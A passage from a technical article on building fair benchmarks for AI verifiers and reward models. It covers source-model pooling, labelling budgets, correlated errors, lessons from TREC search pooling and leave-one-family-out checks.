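Liu and colleagues add that Claude Sonnet 4, the only model that both voted and was tested, scored lower than Claude Opus 4.1. This is weak evidence about the filter, since Opus is the larger model and might have scored higher anyway.

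### What a larger or more varied panel changes

A larger panel mainly helps the models on it, because each vote decides fewer questions. It helps less when the new models come from the same lines as the old ones. For models outside the panel, the mix of model lines matters more than the panel's size. Giving each line one seat removes most of the disadvantage that Li measured for a dominant line. Some of that disadvantage shifts to the lines that gained a seat, which lost between 0.05 and 0.26 points in six of seven comparisons. Li did not test whether a more varied panel produces a more accurate ranking.

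*ProactiveBench* (2026), which tests whether models ask for help when an image does not show enough, has one of the broadest panels, with 22 models from ten families. The paper argues that the filter will not affect future models because they will all face the same data. But the Llama-2 descendants also faced the same questions as the other models, and identical questions can still suit some models better than others.

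A larger or more varied panel of models would not have fixed the Ukrainian exam. Suppose GPT-5.6 had joined seven weaker models, and the panel removed a question only if most of them could answer it blind. The questions that only GPT-5.6 could answer blind would have stayed, and adding more weak models would have made this worse. It helps to include the strongest models available and remove a question if *any* panel member can answer it blind. Even then, a later model may find clues that all of today's models miss.

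The strict rule, which keeps a question only if every model on the panel fails it, suits a filter for giveaway questions, because nobody needs to rank models by their blind scores. It works badly for removing easy questions from a benchmark that ranks models. The panel models fail every remaining question, as with the exact-answer questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, so their scores can't be compared with those of models outside the panel. The rule also keeps almost every question with a wrong answer key, since correct answers to it are marked wrong. Phang and colleagues thought that using several models together as adversaries might be fairer to each one, but they expected ambiguous questions to remain, because filtering with each of their 18 models had selected for them.

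Li recommends that builders publish the panel's members and their model lines, the voting rule, including how it treats ties, and each member's result on each question. With MMLU-Pro's votes, anyone could rerun the filter without the Llama-2 models and see which questions would return to the benchmark.

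## Choosing which models to pool and how many outputs to take from each

Before choosing source models, a benchmark builder has to decide which models' errors a verifier should be able to catch. This decision matters a lot. Suppose three models handle the same kind of request, and one verifier checks all their answers.

| Model | Family | Share of requests | Failure rate | Errors per 1,000 requests | Errors the verifier catches |
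|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | First | 60% | 5% | 30 | 60% |
| Q | First | 30% | 10% | 30 | 70% |
| R | Second | 10% | 20% | 20 | 90% |

If the benchmark is meant to represent the models in use now, each model should be weighted by the number of errors its users encounter. P handles six times as many requests as R but fails a quarter as often, so it produces only 1.5 times as many errors. P and Q each account for 37.5% of the errors and R for 25%, and the verifier catches about 71% of them. Weighting by requests alone would give 66%, because it doesn't account for P's low failure rate.

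Giving the two families equal weight raises the figure to 77.5%, because R then counts for half. Equal weighting suits a public benchmark whose users run many different models, or a builder who lacks good usage data. If the benchmark is meant for future models, and P is the newest and strongest of the three, P's 60% is probably the best guide.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a test of hallucination detectors on summaries, draws its models from eight anecdotally popular families. It generally uses the smallest model of each family's latest generation, because people use cheap models more widely. Each model summarized the same passages once, so more popular models did not count for more. The GPT and Llama families counted double because each had two models in the pool.

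One source is enough when a verifier will check only one model's answers. A company in this position should test the verifier on errors that model made on the company's own tasks, since errors by other models would make the score less relevant. All responses in *VerifyBench* (2025) come from QwQ-32B, so it would suit someone who wants to check that model, but it can't show how a verifier's catch rate varies between models. If the company replaces its model, it needs to collect new errors for the test, since even a direct successor can fail in new ways.

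A pooled score can mislead someone who monitors only one model. Malik and colleagues found that training a model with a reward model could go much worse when the two came from different lineages, so the reward model with the highest score on their benchmark was not always the best choice.

### Dividing a labelling budget

Labelling errors is expensive, so a benchmark builder must choose between taking many errors from a few models and a few errors from many. Suppose a verifier catches about 70% of errors on average, and its catch rate varies between source models with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The builder can afford to label 400 errors and wants to estimate the average catch rate over a large population of models.

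The estimate can be off because the chosen models are unusually easy or hard to check, or because the chosen errors are. With $k$ source models, $n$ errors in all, an average catch rate $p$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ between models, the standard error is approximately

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For one model, this gives $\sqrt{0.0064 + 0.0005}$, or 8.3 points.

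| Source models | Errors from each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 8.3 points |
| 2 | 200 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 50 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 25 | 3.0 |

When all the errors come from one model, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from which model was chosen, so collecting more errors from it hardly helps. Even 10,000 errors from that model would reduce the standard error only to 8.0 points, while 100 errors spread over four models would reduce it to 6.1.

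The calculation assumes that the builder draws the models at random from the target population and weights them equally, that each error comes from a different question, and that the labels are right. Builders usually choose models they know and can access, so the figures are a rough guide. They don't apply when the target is a short list of named models and the pool includes all of them, because the choice of models then adds no uncertainty. The standard error in that case is 2.3 points.

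The standard deviation of 8 points is also an assumption, and it may be too low for a pool that mixes weak and strong models. In the experiment with mathematical solutions, one verifier's catch rates for two source models were 51 points apart. If the standard deviation were 16 points, the standard error would be 16.2 points for one model and 6.1 for eight.

To compare two verifiers, the builder needs the standard deviation of one verifier's lead over the other across source models. If the same source models are hard for both verifiers to check, the lead varies less than either catch rate, and fewer models may be enough to rank the verifiers. But the lead can also vary a lot, as in the example where a lead of 6 points became a deficit of 12.

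Related models reduce the benefit of pooling. If two models from one family are similarly easy to check, the second reveals less than an unrelated model would. Let $r$ be the correlation between the catch rates for two models of the same family, and suppose that each family supplies $g$ models. The first term under the square root then becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,[1+(g-1)r].$$

The next table applies this to eight models and 400 errors, with a correlation of 0.5.

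| Composition of the pool | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Eight families, one model each | 3.6 points |
| Four families, two models each | 4.2 |
| Two families, four models each | 5.0 |
| One family, eight models | 6.4 |

Eight models from one family are worth slightly less than two unrelated models. The correlation behind this comparison is in how easy the models' errors are to catch. A benchmark builder can't infer it from the error correlations in earlier sections, which measure whether models fail on the same items.

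Adding a model also uses some of the budget, because the builder has to get access to it, check its set-up and run it until it has failed often enough. Suppose each model uses as much of the budget as labelling ten errors, and the whole budget is worth 400 labels. The standard error is then 4.7 points with four unrelated models, 3.8 with eight, 3.6 with fourteen and 3.7 with twenty. Going from four models to eight is worthwhile, but the exact number matters little after that.

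### Why repeated samples from one model are no substitute

Running one model many times on the same questions is an easy way to collect errors, but the model often repeats the same error. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) had models answer questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 20 times each. For questions where the most common answer was wrong, they counted how many of the wrong answers agreed. On many of these questions, every wrong answer was the same. Wrong answers from larger models and models built for reasoning agreed even more.

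Their selection exaggerates the effect somewhat, because a wrong answer is more likely to win the vote when the errors agree. Different mistakes may also lead to the same answer, as on any multiple-choice test. Still, a builder who keeps all 20 attempts at such a question may have little more than the same error worded 20 ways.

How often errors repeat depends on the task. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared repeated tests run by different people with various prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in every person's test, though a few of these questions seem to have a faulty answer key. On AIME, where the answer is a whole number rather than one of four options, confident failures often had no single recurring wrong answer, and many outputs contained no readable answer.

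Numerical estimates allow a more exact calculation of what repetition is worth. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models made rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The errors of two attempts by the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for attempts by two different models. If every pair among $n$ estimates has the correlation $\rho$, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

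$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. Thirty attempts by one model are therefore worth 1.1 independent ones. By the same formula, single attempts by thirty different models would be worth about 1.7, so changing the model helps, but much of the error belongs to the question and only new questions can dilute it.

Repeated attempts at the same question affect the labelling budget in the same way. Suppose that one model's 400 errors come from 20 attempts at each of 20 questions, and that the verifier's results on two attempts at the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The 400 errors give about as much information as 38 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 8.3 to 10.9 points.

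In a second experiment, Shen and Yao tested whether other models can correct errors that one model tends to repeat. They selected questions on which Qwen3-8B had changed its answer while reasoning, and gave each one to a panel. The panel was either three further runs of Qwen3-8B or one run each of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o mini. Each panel member solved the question from scratch and voted for one of the two original answers or for a third.

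| Question set | Three runs of Qwen3-8B | Three different models |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 51.2% | 55.8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 19.2% | 53.9% |
| MuSiQue | 24.5% | 54.7% |

The different models did much better on two of the three sets. Some of this gain may come from ability, since Llama-3.3-70B is far larger than Qwen3-8B and the questions had already proved difficult for Qwen3-8B.

Expanding the mixed panel from three models to five did not help. Over 119 questions from three sets, the panel of five got 61 right and the panel of three got 62. A larger benchmark pool could still help, because an extra source model can add a kind of error that the benchmark lacked, whereas an extra voter matters only when it changes the majority.

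### Spreading sources over families, strengths and dates

Models from different families rarely all make the same mistake. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on a wrong answer to only 6 of 198 GPQA problems and none of 530 mathematics problems. Two of those six answers were correct but were marked wrong because of their form. In a third case, all four models gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram.

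Models' mistakes can be much more alike when the questions offer tempting wrong options. Manrique and colleagues tested models on law questions, and those that failed usually chose the same wrong option. Adding models to a pool brings little variety on such questions, so a benchmark builder would do better to add questions.

Company names are only a rough guide to which models are unrelated. The study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between same-family pairs and other pairs, while Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies that gave almost identical wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) links shared failures to inferred differences in how models were made. Its measure of shared wrong answers compares each pair of models with the other models' answers to the same question, to account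 for wrong options that many models tend to choose.

A pilot study can measure how much a verifier's catch rate depends on which model made the errors. If a builder labels 25 errors from each of eight models, chance alone will give the observed catch rates a standard deviation of about 9.2 points. An observed standard deviation of 12.2 points would imply that the true catch rates have a standard deviation of about 8, because variances add ($12.2^2 - 9.2^2 \approx 8^2$). If the observed figure is close to 9, the choice of models probably matters little for that verifier and task.

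Jin and colleagues found that verifiers are worse at checking their own errors. Pooling also reduces the effect of this weakness, because when eight models contribute equally, a verifier's own errors make up only an eighth of the test.

The pool should cover the range of ability in the target population. Weak models supply many errors, but these tend to be easy to spot, so a test made mostly of them can make a verifier look ready for stronger models when it isn't. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, left the less accurate models out of its two hardest question sets. Weak models still belong in the pool if people use them. Reporting catch rates separately for weak and strong models shows how well a verifier handles each.

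Strong models fail so rarely that collecting enough of their failures takes many outputs. Smaller models from the same family can supply some similar failures, since the combined failure profile of three small models in *CritICL* was close to that of a large model in their family. But the small models' errors may be easier to detect, even when they are of the same types.

Release dates matter because researchers keep using a benchmark after its source models have gone out of use. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VerifierBench, which tests whether a verifier can compare a response with a reference answer, and whose source models include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. *AutoVerifier* (August 2026) still used it to test a verifier based partly on GPT-5.4 Mini. Likewise, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) tested judges on the summaries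 that Bao and colleagues had collected, some of which were written by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

If a benchmark is meant to apply to future models, outputs from several generations of models are more useful than outputs from the newest alone, because they can show a trend. Suppose a verifier catches 80% of the errors made by the oldest generation, 74% of those made by the next and 68% of those made by the newest. The average is 74%, but the figure for the next generation would be 62% if the decline continued. Three points are weak grounds for a forecast, but the decline is a reason not to rely on the average. Every generation needs to answer the same questions, since newer models' errors might otherwise seem harder to catch only because they came from harder questions.

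### Equal numbers or natural proportions

Benchmark builders have used quite different rules to decide how many outputs to take from each model. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes all 1,000 attempts by five models at the same 200 tasks, such as finding information on the web or helping a customer. Verifiers have to judge every step as useful, neutral or harmful. The next table compares this benchmark with four others.

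| Benchmark | Source models | Rule for choosing outputs | Stated reason for the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProcessBench*, by Zheng and colleagues | 12, all Qwen or Llama | Equal numbers with right and wrong final answers, balanced between weak and strong models | Varied solution styles |
| *FaithBench*, by Bao and colleagues | 10, from 8 families | One summary per model for each of 66 passages | Earlier tests used few families and many outdated models |
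| *RewardBench 2*, by Malik and colleagues | 20, with a different pool for each subject | Usually one good response and three bad ones per prompt | Reward models slightly prefer text by the model they were built on |
| VerifierBench, by Liu and colleagues | 53 | Responses that verifiers disagreed about | A wide range of answer types and responses |
| *AgentProcessBench*, by Fan and colleagues | 5, from 3 families | One attempt per model at each of 200 tasks | A wide range of behavior and failures |

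Malik and colleagues tested the reason they give. They built reward models on Tulu, Llama and Qwen models and had them score responses from eight models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on the same base model ranked responses from that model, or a close relative, higher than the other reward models did. A benchmark whose good responses came mostly from Llama would therefore favor reward models built on Llama. The reason Bao and colleagues give is partly an assumption, since they supposed that models hallucinate differently and designed the pool accordingly.

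Taking the same number of outputs from each model yields more errors from the models that fail more often. *MPBench* (2025), a test with text and images, for example, drew one solution per problem from each of four models. In *FaithBench*, 73.8% of Command-R's summaries contained a clear and unwelcome hallucination, compared with 39.3% of GPT-4o's, so Command-R supplied nearly twice as many errors.

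In tasks with many steps, the number of failures may not show how many errors a model contributes. Of the five models that Fan and colleagues used, Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks, yet a relatively high share of its steps were correct because it gave up early on difficult tasks. A more persistent model can keep making mistakes after that point. The labelling rule adds to this difference because every later step that depends on a mistake also counts as harmful until the model corrects it, so one early mistake in a long attempt can produce ten harmful steps. A builder who wants each model to contribute equally has to specify whether to equalize outputs, failed outputs or separate mistakes.

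Sampling errors in proportion to how many each model makes is right when the goal is to represent all the errors a group of models produces. It also suits a survey of failure types, such as the one by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, who sampled about a tenth of each model's failures. In a general test of verifiers, however, it can produce a pool that comes almost entirely from one model. For example, a benchmark built this way from Verma's study of structured output would consist mostly of errors by Claude Haiku 4.5.

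The balancing by Zheng and colleagues falls between the two rules. Of the 2,221 faulty solutions, Llama-3.1-8B produced the most, 371, and Qwen2.5-1.5B the fewest, 63. If the models were unrelated, this uneven split would provide about as much diversity as 9.6 equally represented models, only a little less than an even split across all twelve. But the twelve models come from just two families, and Qwen models produced two-thirds of the faulty solutions.

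The mix of models also changes with question difficulty. The two hardest sets contain no outputs from four of the less accurate models, and a software bug kept two of the largest models out of the MATH set. Qwen2.5-72B scored 76.2 as a verifier on the easiest set and 52.2 on the hardest. Harder mathematics probably explains much of that drop, but the change in source models may explain part of it.

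Correct outputs need balancing across models too, or knowing which model wrote a solution can help predict whether it is correct. In the easiest set, GSM8K, Qwen2-1.5B wrote 37 faulty solutions and 4 correct ones, while Qwen2.5-72B wrote 2 faulty and 21 correct. A program that identified which of the twelve models wrote each solution, and chose the more common verdict for that model, could judge 274 of the 400 solutions (68.5%) correctly without checking any mathematics. Calling every solution faulty would score 51.8%. The program would still fail the actual test, which requires finding the first wrong step, and Zheng and colleagues removed some clues to the writer's identity by having one model divide every solution into steps in the same way. A benchmark that tests only whether an answer is right should include similar numbers of right and wrong outputs from each model.

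For a benchmark with many kinds of users, equal numbers of errors per model are a good default, provided that the builder publishes the source of each error. Users can then calculate a catch rate for each model and weight the rates to fit their own target. However, unequal weights can make the combined rate less precise. If eight models supply 50 errors each, and a user gives one model half the weight and divides the rest equally, the standard error of the combined rate is 3.5 points instead of 2.3. A builder who knows the weights in advance can avoid this loss of precision by taking errors from each model in proportion to its weight.

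### Shared prompts or separate ones

When all the source models answer the same prompts, differences between their outputs can't come from differences between the prompts. Bao and colleagues grouped their summaries by passage for this reason. Fan and colleagues kept all five attempts at each task so that readers could compare the models.

However, shared prompts leave fewer distinct questions for the same labelling budget. Suppose the chance of catching an error varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points. With eight unrelated models and 400 errors on 400 different questions, the standard error is 3.6 points, as before. If each model instead supplies one error on each of the same 50 questions, the standard error rises to 4.5 points, because an unusually easy or hard question now affects eight errors at once. But the estimated difference between two source models becomes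 more precise, with a standard error of 8.2 points instead of 9.2.

This second design also requires 50 questions that all eight models fail, which are likely to be very hard or have a faulty answer key. A builder can avoid this by choosing the prompts first and keeping both right and wrong outputs, as Fan and colleagues did. A reasonable compromise is to give all the models a small common set of questions for comparison and use the rest of the budget on separate questions for each model.

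Benchmark designers must also decide whether the responses that a verifier compares should come from one model or several. In most of *RewardBench 2*, the good and bad responses to a prompt can come from different models. For prompts with a precise constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u", Malik and colleagues took all four responses from the same model. Otherwise, a well-written response that broke the constraint might be compared with a poor one that followed it, and it would be unclear which one a reward model should prefer.

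The choice mattered less for factual accuracy. Malik and colleagues compared sets that drew all four responses from one model with sets that mixed models, and found no clear difference in difficulty. Reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. Natural errors were harder to detect than injected ones but too few to use alone, so the final version includes both.

### When selection changes the pool

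Starting with a large pool does not guarantee a varied benchmark. Liu and colleagues began with more than 1.32 million responses from 53 models. They had three Qwen2.5 models judge each response and dropped those on which all three agreed. They then had DeepSeek-V3 judge the rest with several prompts and removed the responses on which its verdicts agreed. People labelled about 5,000 of the remaining responses, and 2,817 entered VerifierBench. Of these, 1,526 are wrong and 199 are unusable because of faults such as garbled text or a broken question.

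The selection removed near-copies of wrong responses, which reduces repeated errors. But it also depended on how hard each response was to judge, so a model whose answers are usually clear could have been almost eliminated. With equal shares, each model would supply about 29 of the wrong responses, but a few models with confusing formats could supply most of them. Human review can also change the shares. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their solutions because the experts could not agree, but they published the number of faulty and correct solutions that remained from each model. Readers need these final counts, rather than the number of models at the start, to judge how diverse a pool is.

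## Checking that a pooled benchmark is fair to models outside the pool

Researchers who test search engines have used pools since the early 1990s, and have developed ways to check whether a pool is fair to systems that did not contribute to it. A search test needs documents, questions, and judgments about which documents are relevant to each question, but there are too many combinations for people to judge them all. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) describes TREC-8, the 1999 round of an annual search evaluation, which had about 525,000 documents and 50 questions, or 26 million combinations. The organizers merged the top 100 documents for each question from 71 sets of results into a pool and had people judge the 86,830 combinations in it. Every document outside the pool counts as irrelevant.

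This last rule can lower a new system's score. If the system returns ten documents for a question and six are relevant, but the judges saw only four of those six, its precision is measured as 40% instead of 60%. *RMITB at TREC COVID 2020* (Benham, Moffat and Culpepper, 2020) describes a set of results that the organizers of TREC-COVID, a search test on pandemic research, left out of the first pool. With judgments from later rounds, that set would have ranked 35 places higher on one metric. In *Building Reusable Test Collections*, Voorhees calls a test fair if it has no bias against the systems that helped to build it, and reusable if it is also fair to other systems.

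To estimate how much a system would lose by being outside the pool, researchers remove the relevant documents that only one contributing team found, rescore all the systems and see how far that team falls. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) reports that scores changed by an average of 0.8% on TREC-8, no more than they might change with different human judges.

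A system by Sabir Research lost far more in a 2005 test, which used a collection of about a million news stories and pooled the top 55 documents per question from each of 50 sets of results. Most systems looked for the words in a question's title, but Sabir's used words from documents that people had judged relevant to the same questions in an older collection. Of the 2,750 documents it contributed, about 405 were relevant and came from no other system. Without those documents, its average precision, a score that rewards finding relevant documents early, would have dropped from 0.266 to 0.202.

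Buckley and colleagues explain that a large collection has so many documents containing the title words that these fill the top places in most systems' results. Fifty sets of results, several produced with human help, were not varied enough to prevent this. On a collection of 25 million web pages, removing a team's documents changed scores by only 3.9% on average, but this test cannot detect documents that every team missed. Buckley and colleagues suspect the same bias there because nearly all the contributors searched for title words.

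### Old pools and neural systems

Neural search systems, which can match texts that share few words, later allowed a direct test of pools built from older kinds of systems. In *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020) used results from 27 neural and 11 traditional systems. They built pools from the top ten results of about half the traditional systems, ranked the neural systems using only the relevance judgments for those pools, and compared this ranking with the one from the full pool. By their main metric, about 16% of the pairs of neural systems were in the wrong order. When the pools came from half of the neural systems instead, about 8% of the pairs among the remaining neural systems were in the wrong order. The traditional pools also drew on fewer systems, which may account for part of the gap.

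Voorhees and colleagues found almost no such problem with TREC-8. They ran three neural systems and two newer keyword systems on the old questions, added 52 sets of results that the 1999 pool had left out, and had people judge the 3,842 new documents near the top of the results. Only 158 were relevant. When they rescored all 134 sets of results, about 30 of the 8,911 pairs of sets changed order.

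The TREC-8 pool was ten times as deep as the pools that Yilmaz and colleagues simulated, and people had refined some of its searches by hand. Those hand-refined searches found 1,131 relevant documents that the other searches missed. The newly added results, including the neural ones, would have recovered fewer than 100 of them. Voorhees and colleagues caution that a future method could still find relevant documents that every search so far has missed.

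A pool with many contributors can still favor one type of system. *BEIR* (2021), a collection of search tests, includes TREC-COVID, on which the neural system ANCE scored 0.654 and BM25, a standard keyword program, scored 0.656. These scores use nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. After the researchers judged 980 previously unjudged documents from all the systems they tested, ANCE rose to 0.735 and BM25 only to 0.668.

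The share of a system's top results that nobody has judged gives some warning that a pooled benchmark may be unfair to it. This share was 14.4% for ANCE and 6.4% for BM25. But *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (2020), which introduced ANCE, points out that the share reflects how much a system differs from the contributors rather than its quality. In *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval* (2024), more than half of every system's top ten results had no judgment. BM25 led before the researchers added the missing judgments, and it still led by at least 6.7 points afterwards.

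### A test by model family

In September 2026, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues applied the same idea to model families in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*. They tested five embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare them. They ran each model alone and combined with BM25, and also ran BM25 alone, for a total of 11 systems in six families. GPT-4.1 judged every document that any system ranked in its top 100. For each family in turn, Nelson and colleagues then marked as irrelevant any document that only that family had found.

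| Dataset | Pairs of systems that swapped places | Largest loss in nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 10 | 0.055 |
| FiQA | 8 | 0.033 |
| FinRAGBench-V | 1 | 0.012 |
| Natural Questions | 0 | 0.008 |

The families' results overlapped more on Natural Questions, so leaving one family out removed little. Benchmark builders therefore can't treat a good result on one dataset as evidence about another.

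Judging the documents that each new system adds to the pool removed all 19 ranking errors. This result was almost guaranteed, because the fully judged ranking was the standard of comparison. The more useful finding is that the extra judging is affordable. In a company's search project, Nelson and colleagues started with 5 systems, expanded to 62, and paid about $800 for 766,350 judgments.

Complete judgments can still be biased. *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (2026) cites evidence that language models acting as judges may favor traditional search systems over neural ones. When Nelson and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the TREC-COVID pool again, its judgments differed from GPT-4.1's on 27% of the documents, but 89% of system pairs stayed in the same order.

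### Why a missing failure type is harder to notice

A benchmark for verifiers pools errors instead of documents, so a gap in the pool affects scores differently. In a retrieval benchmark, an unjudged document counts as irrelevant, so the system that found it scores lower. A verifier benchmark doesn't test for a type of failure that no source model supplied. If it has no invented citations, for example, a verifier scores the same whether or not it can detect them.

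Buckley and colleagues note that in a search test, missing judgments can only lower a new system's score, so if a new method beats published results, the improvement is real. When a benchmark for verifiers is missing errors, their scores can be too high or too low, so an apparent improvement may disappear once those errors are added.

Users of a search test can also count the unjudged documents in their results. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), an overview of TREC-COVID, advises them to require larger score differences when one system has many more unjudged documents than another. Users of a verifier benchmark can't make a similar count from the verifier's results, because the verifier receives only errors that are in the benchmark.

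The best substitute is to run a model from a family outside the pool, label 50 of its errors and count how many belong to types that are rare or absent in the benchmark. If none do, such types probably make up less than about 6% of that model's errors on the same kind of task. If ten do, the benchmark needs new material before anyone uses it to choose a verifier for that model.

### Leaving out one family at a time

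The *leave-one-family-out test* applies the search researchers' method to a benchmark of errors. The builder needs to record each error's source model, family and failure type, and whether each verifier caught it. Related models should count as one family even if different companies released them. Otherwise, a close relative left in the pool may supply the same errors and hide the effect of removing a family.

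The builder removes all of one model family's outputs, recalculates every verifier's score from the rest, and compares the new ranking with the original. The builder then restores those outputs and repeats the process for the next family. This doesn't require rerunning any verifier.

In the following invented example, three families supply 100 errors each, and the table gives the share of errors that three verifiers catch.

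| Errors in the benchmark | Verifier J | Verifier K | Verifier M |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three families | 68% | 70% | 60% |
| Without the first family | 62% | 70% | 59% |
| Without the second family | 65% | 71% | 60% |
| Without the third family | 77% | 69% | 61% |

K leads J unless the third family is removed from the pool, in which case J leads by 8 points. The reversal is due to invented citations, which make up 40 of the third family's 100 errors and don't occur in the other families. J catches 8 of these 40 errors and K catches 30. Each catches 42 of the remaining 60.

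The third family should stay in the benchmark if people use its models. But removing it shows that if the builder had never included it, J would have looked clearly better than K, and the scores would not have revealed J's weakness with citations. A family that is actually missing from the benchmark could matter just as much. The builder can look for a second source of invented citations to find out whether the problem is peculiar to one family, and should tell users that the choice between J and K depends on including the third family.

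Some ranks will change whichever errors the builder removes, so the test needs a control. The builder can repeatedly remove 100 errors at random and see how the ranking changes. If J's and K's results on each error are unrelated, J would overtake K in almost a quarter of these trials, because they start only 2 points apart, so the change of rank is weak evidence by itself. But removing the third family shifts the gap between them by 10 points, whereas random removal would typically shift it by less than 3. If several errors come from the same question, the control should remove whole questions.

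*DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to people in crisis, shows another reason for a control. Three models judged the responses of 25 models, 11 of which belonged to the same family as a judge. The researchers rescored each of these 11 without the judge from its family. The leader stayed the same, and no model moved more than five places. However, removing a lenient judge takes away more favorable votes than removing a strict one, whether or not the judge favors its own family. The researchers therefore compared each change with the effect expected from removing that judge, and found no material advantage for any family. Similarly, removing a family whose errors are easy to catch from the pool lowers every verifier's score, so the gaps between verifiers matter more than the scores themselves.

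Counting changes of rank can also miss a loss of precision. Otero, Parapar and Ferro (2023) point out in *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* that reducing the set of judgments can leave the ranking of systems intact but make the differences between them no longer statistically significant. They recommend checking which differences remain significant, including those that involve systems outside the pool. A benchmark of errors needs the same check, because removing a third of the errors widens every margin of error.

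If a panel of models filtered the questions, the builder has to remove the family's votes, rerun the filter and score the models on the new selection. This requires the questions the filter discarded as well as those it kept. The scores should come from new answers, because a model's vote can lower its score on the answers used for that vote.

### Recognizing the author instead of the error

In a pool such as *ProcessBench*, knowing which model wrote a solution helps predict whether it is correct. A verifier that can recognize the model could use this as a shortcut.

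It is often easy to tell which model wrote a reply. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 replies to the same prompts from each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 replies per model and tested it on the rest. In further tests, they had another model rewrite the replies and trained the classifier on the rewritten versions.

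| Texts | Possible authors | Correct author | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | Five chat models | 97.1% | 20% |
| Paraphrases | The same five | 91.4% | 20% |
| Chinese translations | The same five | 91.8% | 20% |
| Summaries | The same five | 58.1% | 20% |
| Original replies | Four sizes of Qwen2.5 | 59.8% | 25% |

Much of the information is in word choice, since the classifier was still right 88.9% of the time after the words were shuffled. Asking for plain text reduces the differences only a little, lowering accuracy from 96.3% to 91.4% in a separate test with four smaller models.

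A text's source model is harder to identify when the task leaves less freedom. In *Beyond Via* (2026), models polished existing paper abstracts. A classifier told two models apart 80% to 90% of the time, but its accuracy was only about 60% with four possible classes. Short mathematical solutions might be even harder to attribute, so the 97.1% figure is not a general estimate for benchmarks.

Even if a benchmark has equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, a verifier can still take the shortcut of judging an output by which model wrote it. For example, if the benchmark has 100 outputs from a weak model and 100 from a strong one, the verifier could reject everything by the weak model and accept everything by the strong one.

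| Source | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs | Right outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 80 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Strong model | 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

It judges 160 of the 200 outputs correctly, or 80%, without checking any of them. Pairing a right and a wrong answer to every question does not help either if the strong model supplies most of the right answers.

A verifier that has never learned the source models' records can't follow this strategy exactly. The risk is greatest for a verifier trained on labelled outputs from the same models, because it can learn to associate a style with a verdict. Sun and colleagues showed that the information is available, but they did not test whether verifiers use it.

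With 50 right and 50 wrong outputs from each model, a verifier that guessed based only on which model wrote an output would be right half the time. If a strong model produces too few failures for an even split, the benchmark's builder can keep the uneven numbers and correct the scoring. For each model, the builder averages the share of wrong outputs that the verifier rejects and the share of right outputs that it accepts, then averages the results across models. Under this scoring, the verifier in the table gets 50% for each model and 50% overall. The correction still needs a reasonable number of right and wrong outputs from each model, since a rate based on two failures is almost useless.

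Reporting scores by source exposes a verifier that judges answers by which model wrote them, even when the overall score doesn't. Such a verifier would reject all of one model's answers and accept all of another's, right or wrong, which no competent verifier would do. The builder can also publish the score that a program would get by always giving the more common verdict for each source. Trained verifiers can be tested on a model family whose outputs were not in their training data.

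Rewriting the outputs is a poor way to hide which model wrote them. Sun and colleagues found that paraphrasing and translation do little to hide the source. Summaries hide it better, but they may leave out the error that the verifier should find. Any model that rewrites the outputs may also correct errors or add its own.

### What to publish

Other people can repeat these checks only if the builder publishes enough detail. The builder should list each source model's exact version, date and settings, because a new version can fail in different ways from its predecessor. They should also report the final numbers of right and wrong outputs from each model, and of outputs showing each failure type.

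A benchmark should state its sampling rule precisely enough for readers to work out what the rule leaves out. *NeuCLIRBench* (2025), a search test in several languages, states how many documents each set of results contributed to the pool, which varied but was never below 20. Its main metric uses the top 20 results, so readers can tell that every contributor has complete judgments for that metric.

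If the builder samples at random, the rule should include the probabilities. Schnabel, Frazier and colleagues (2016), in *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions*, show that known probabilities allow an unbiased estimate even from a lopsided sample. Each item counts in proportion to

$$w = \frac{\text{share in the target population}}{\text{probability of selection}}.$$

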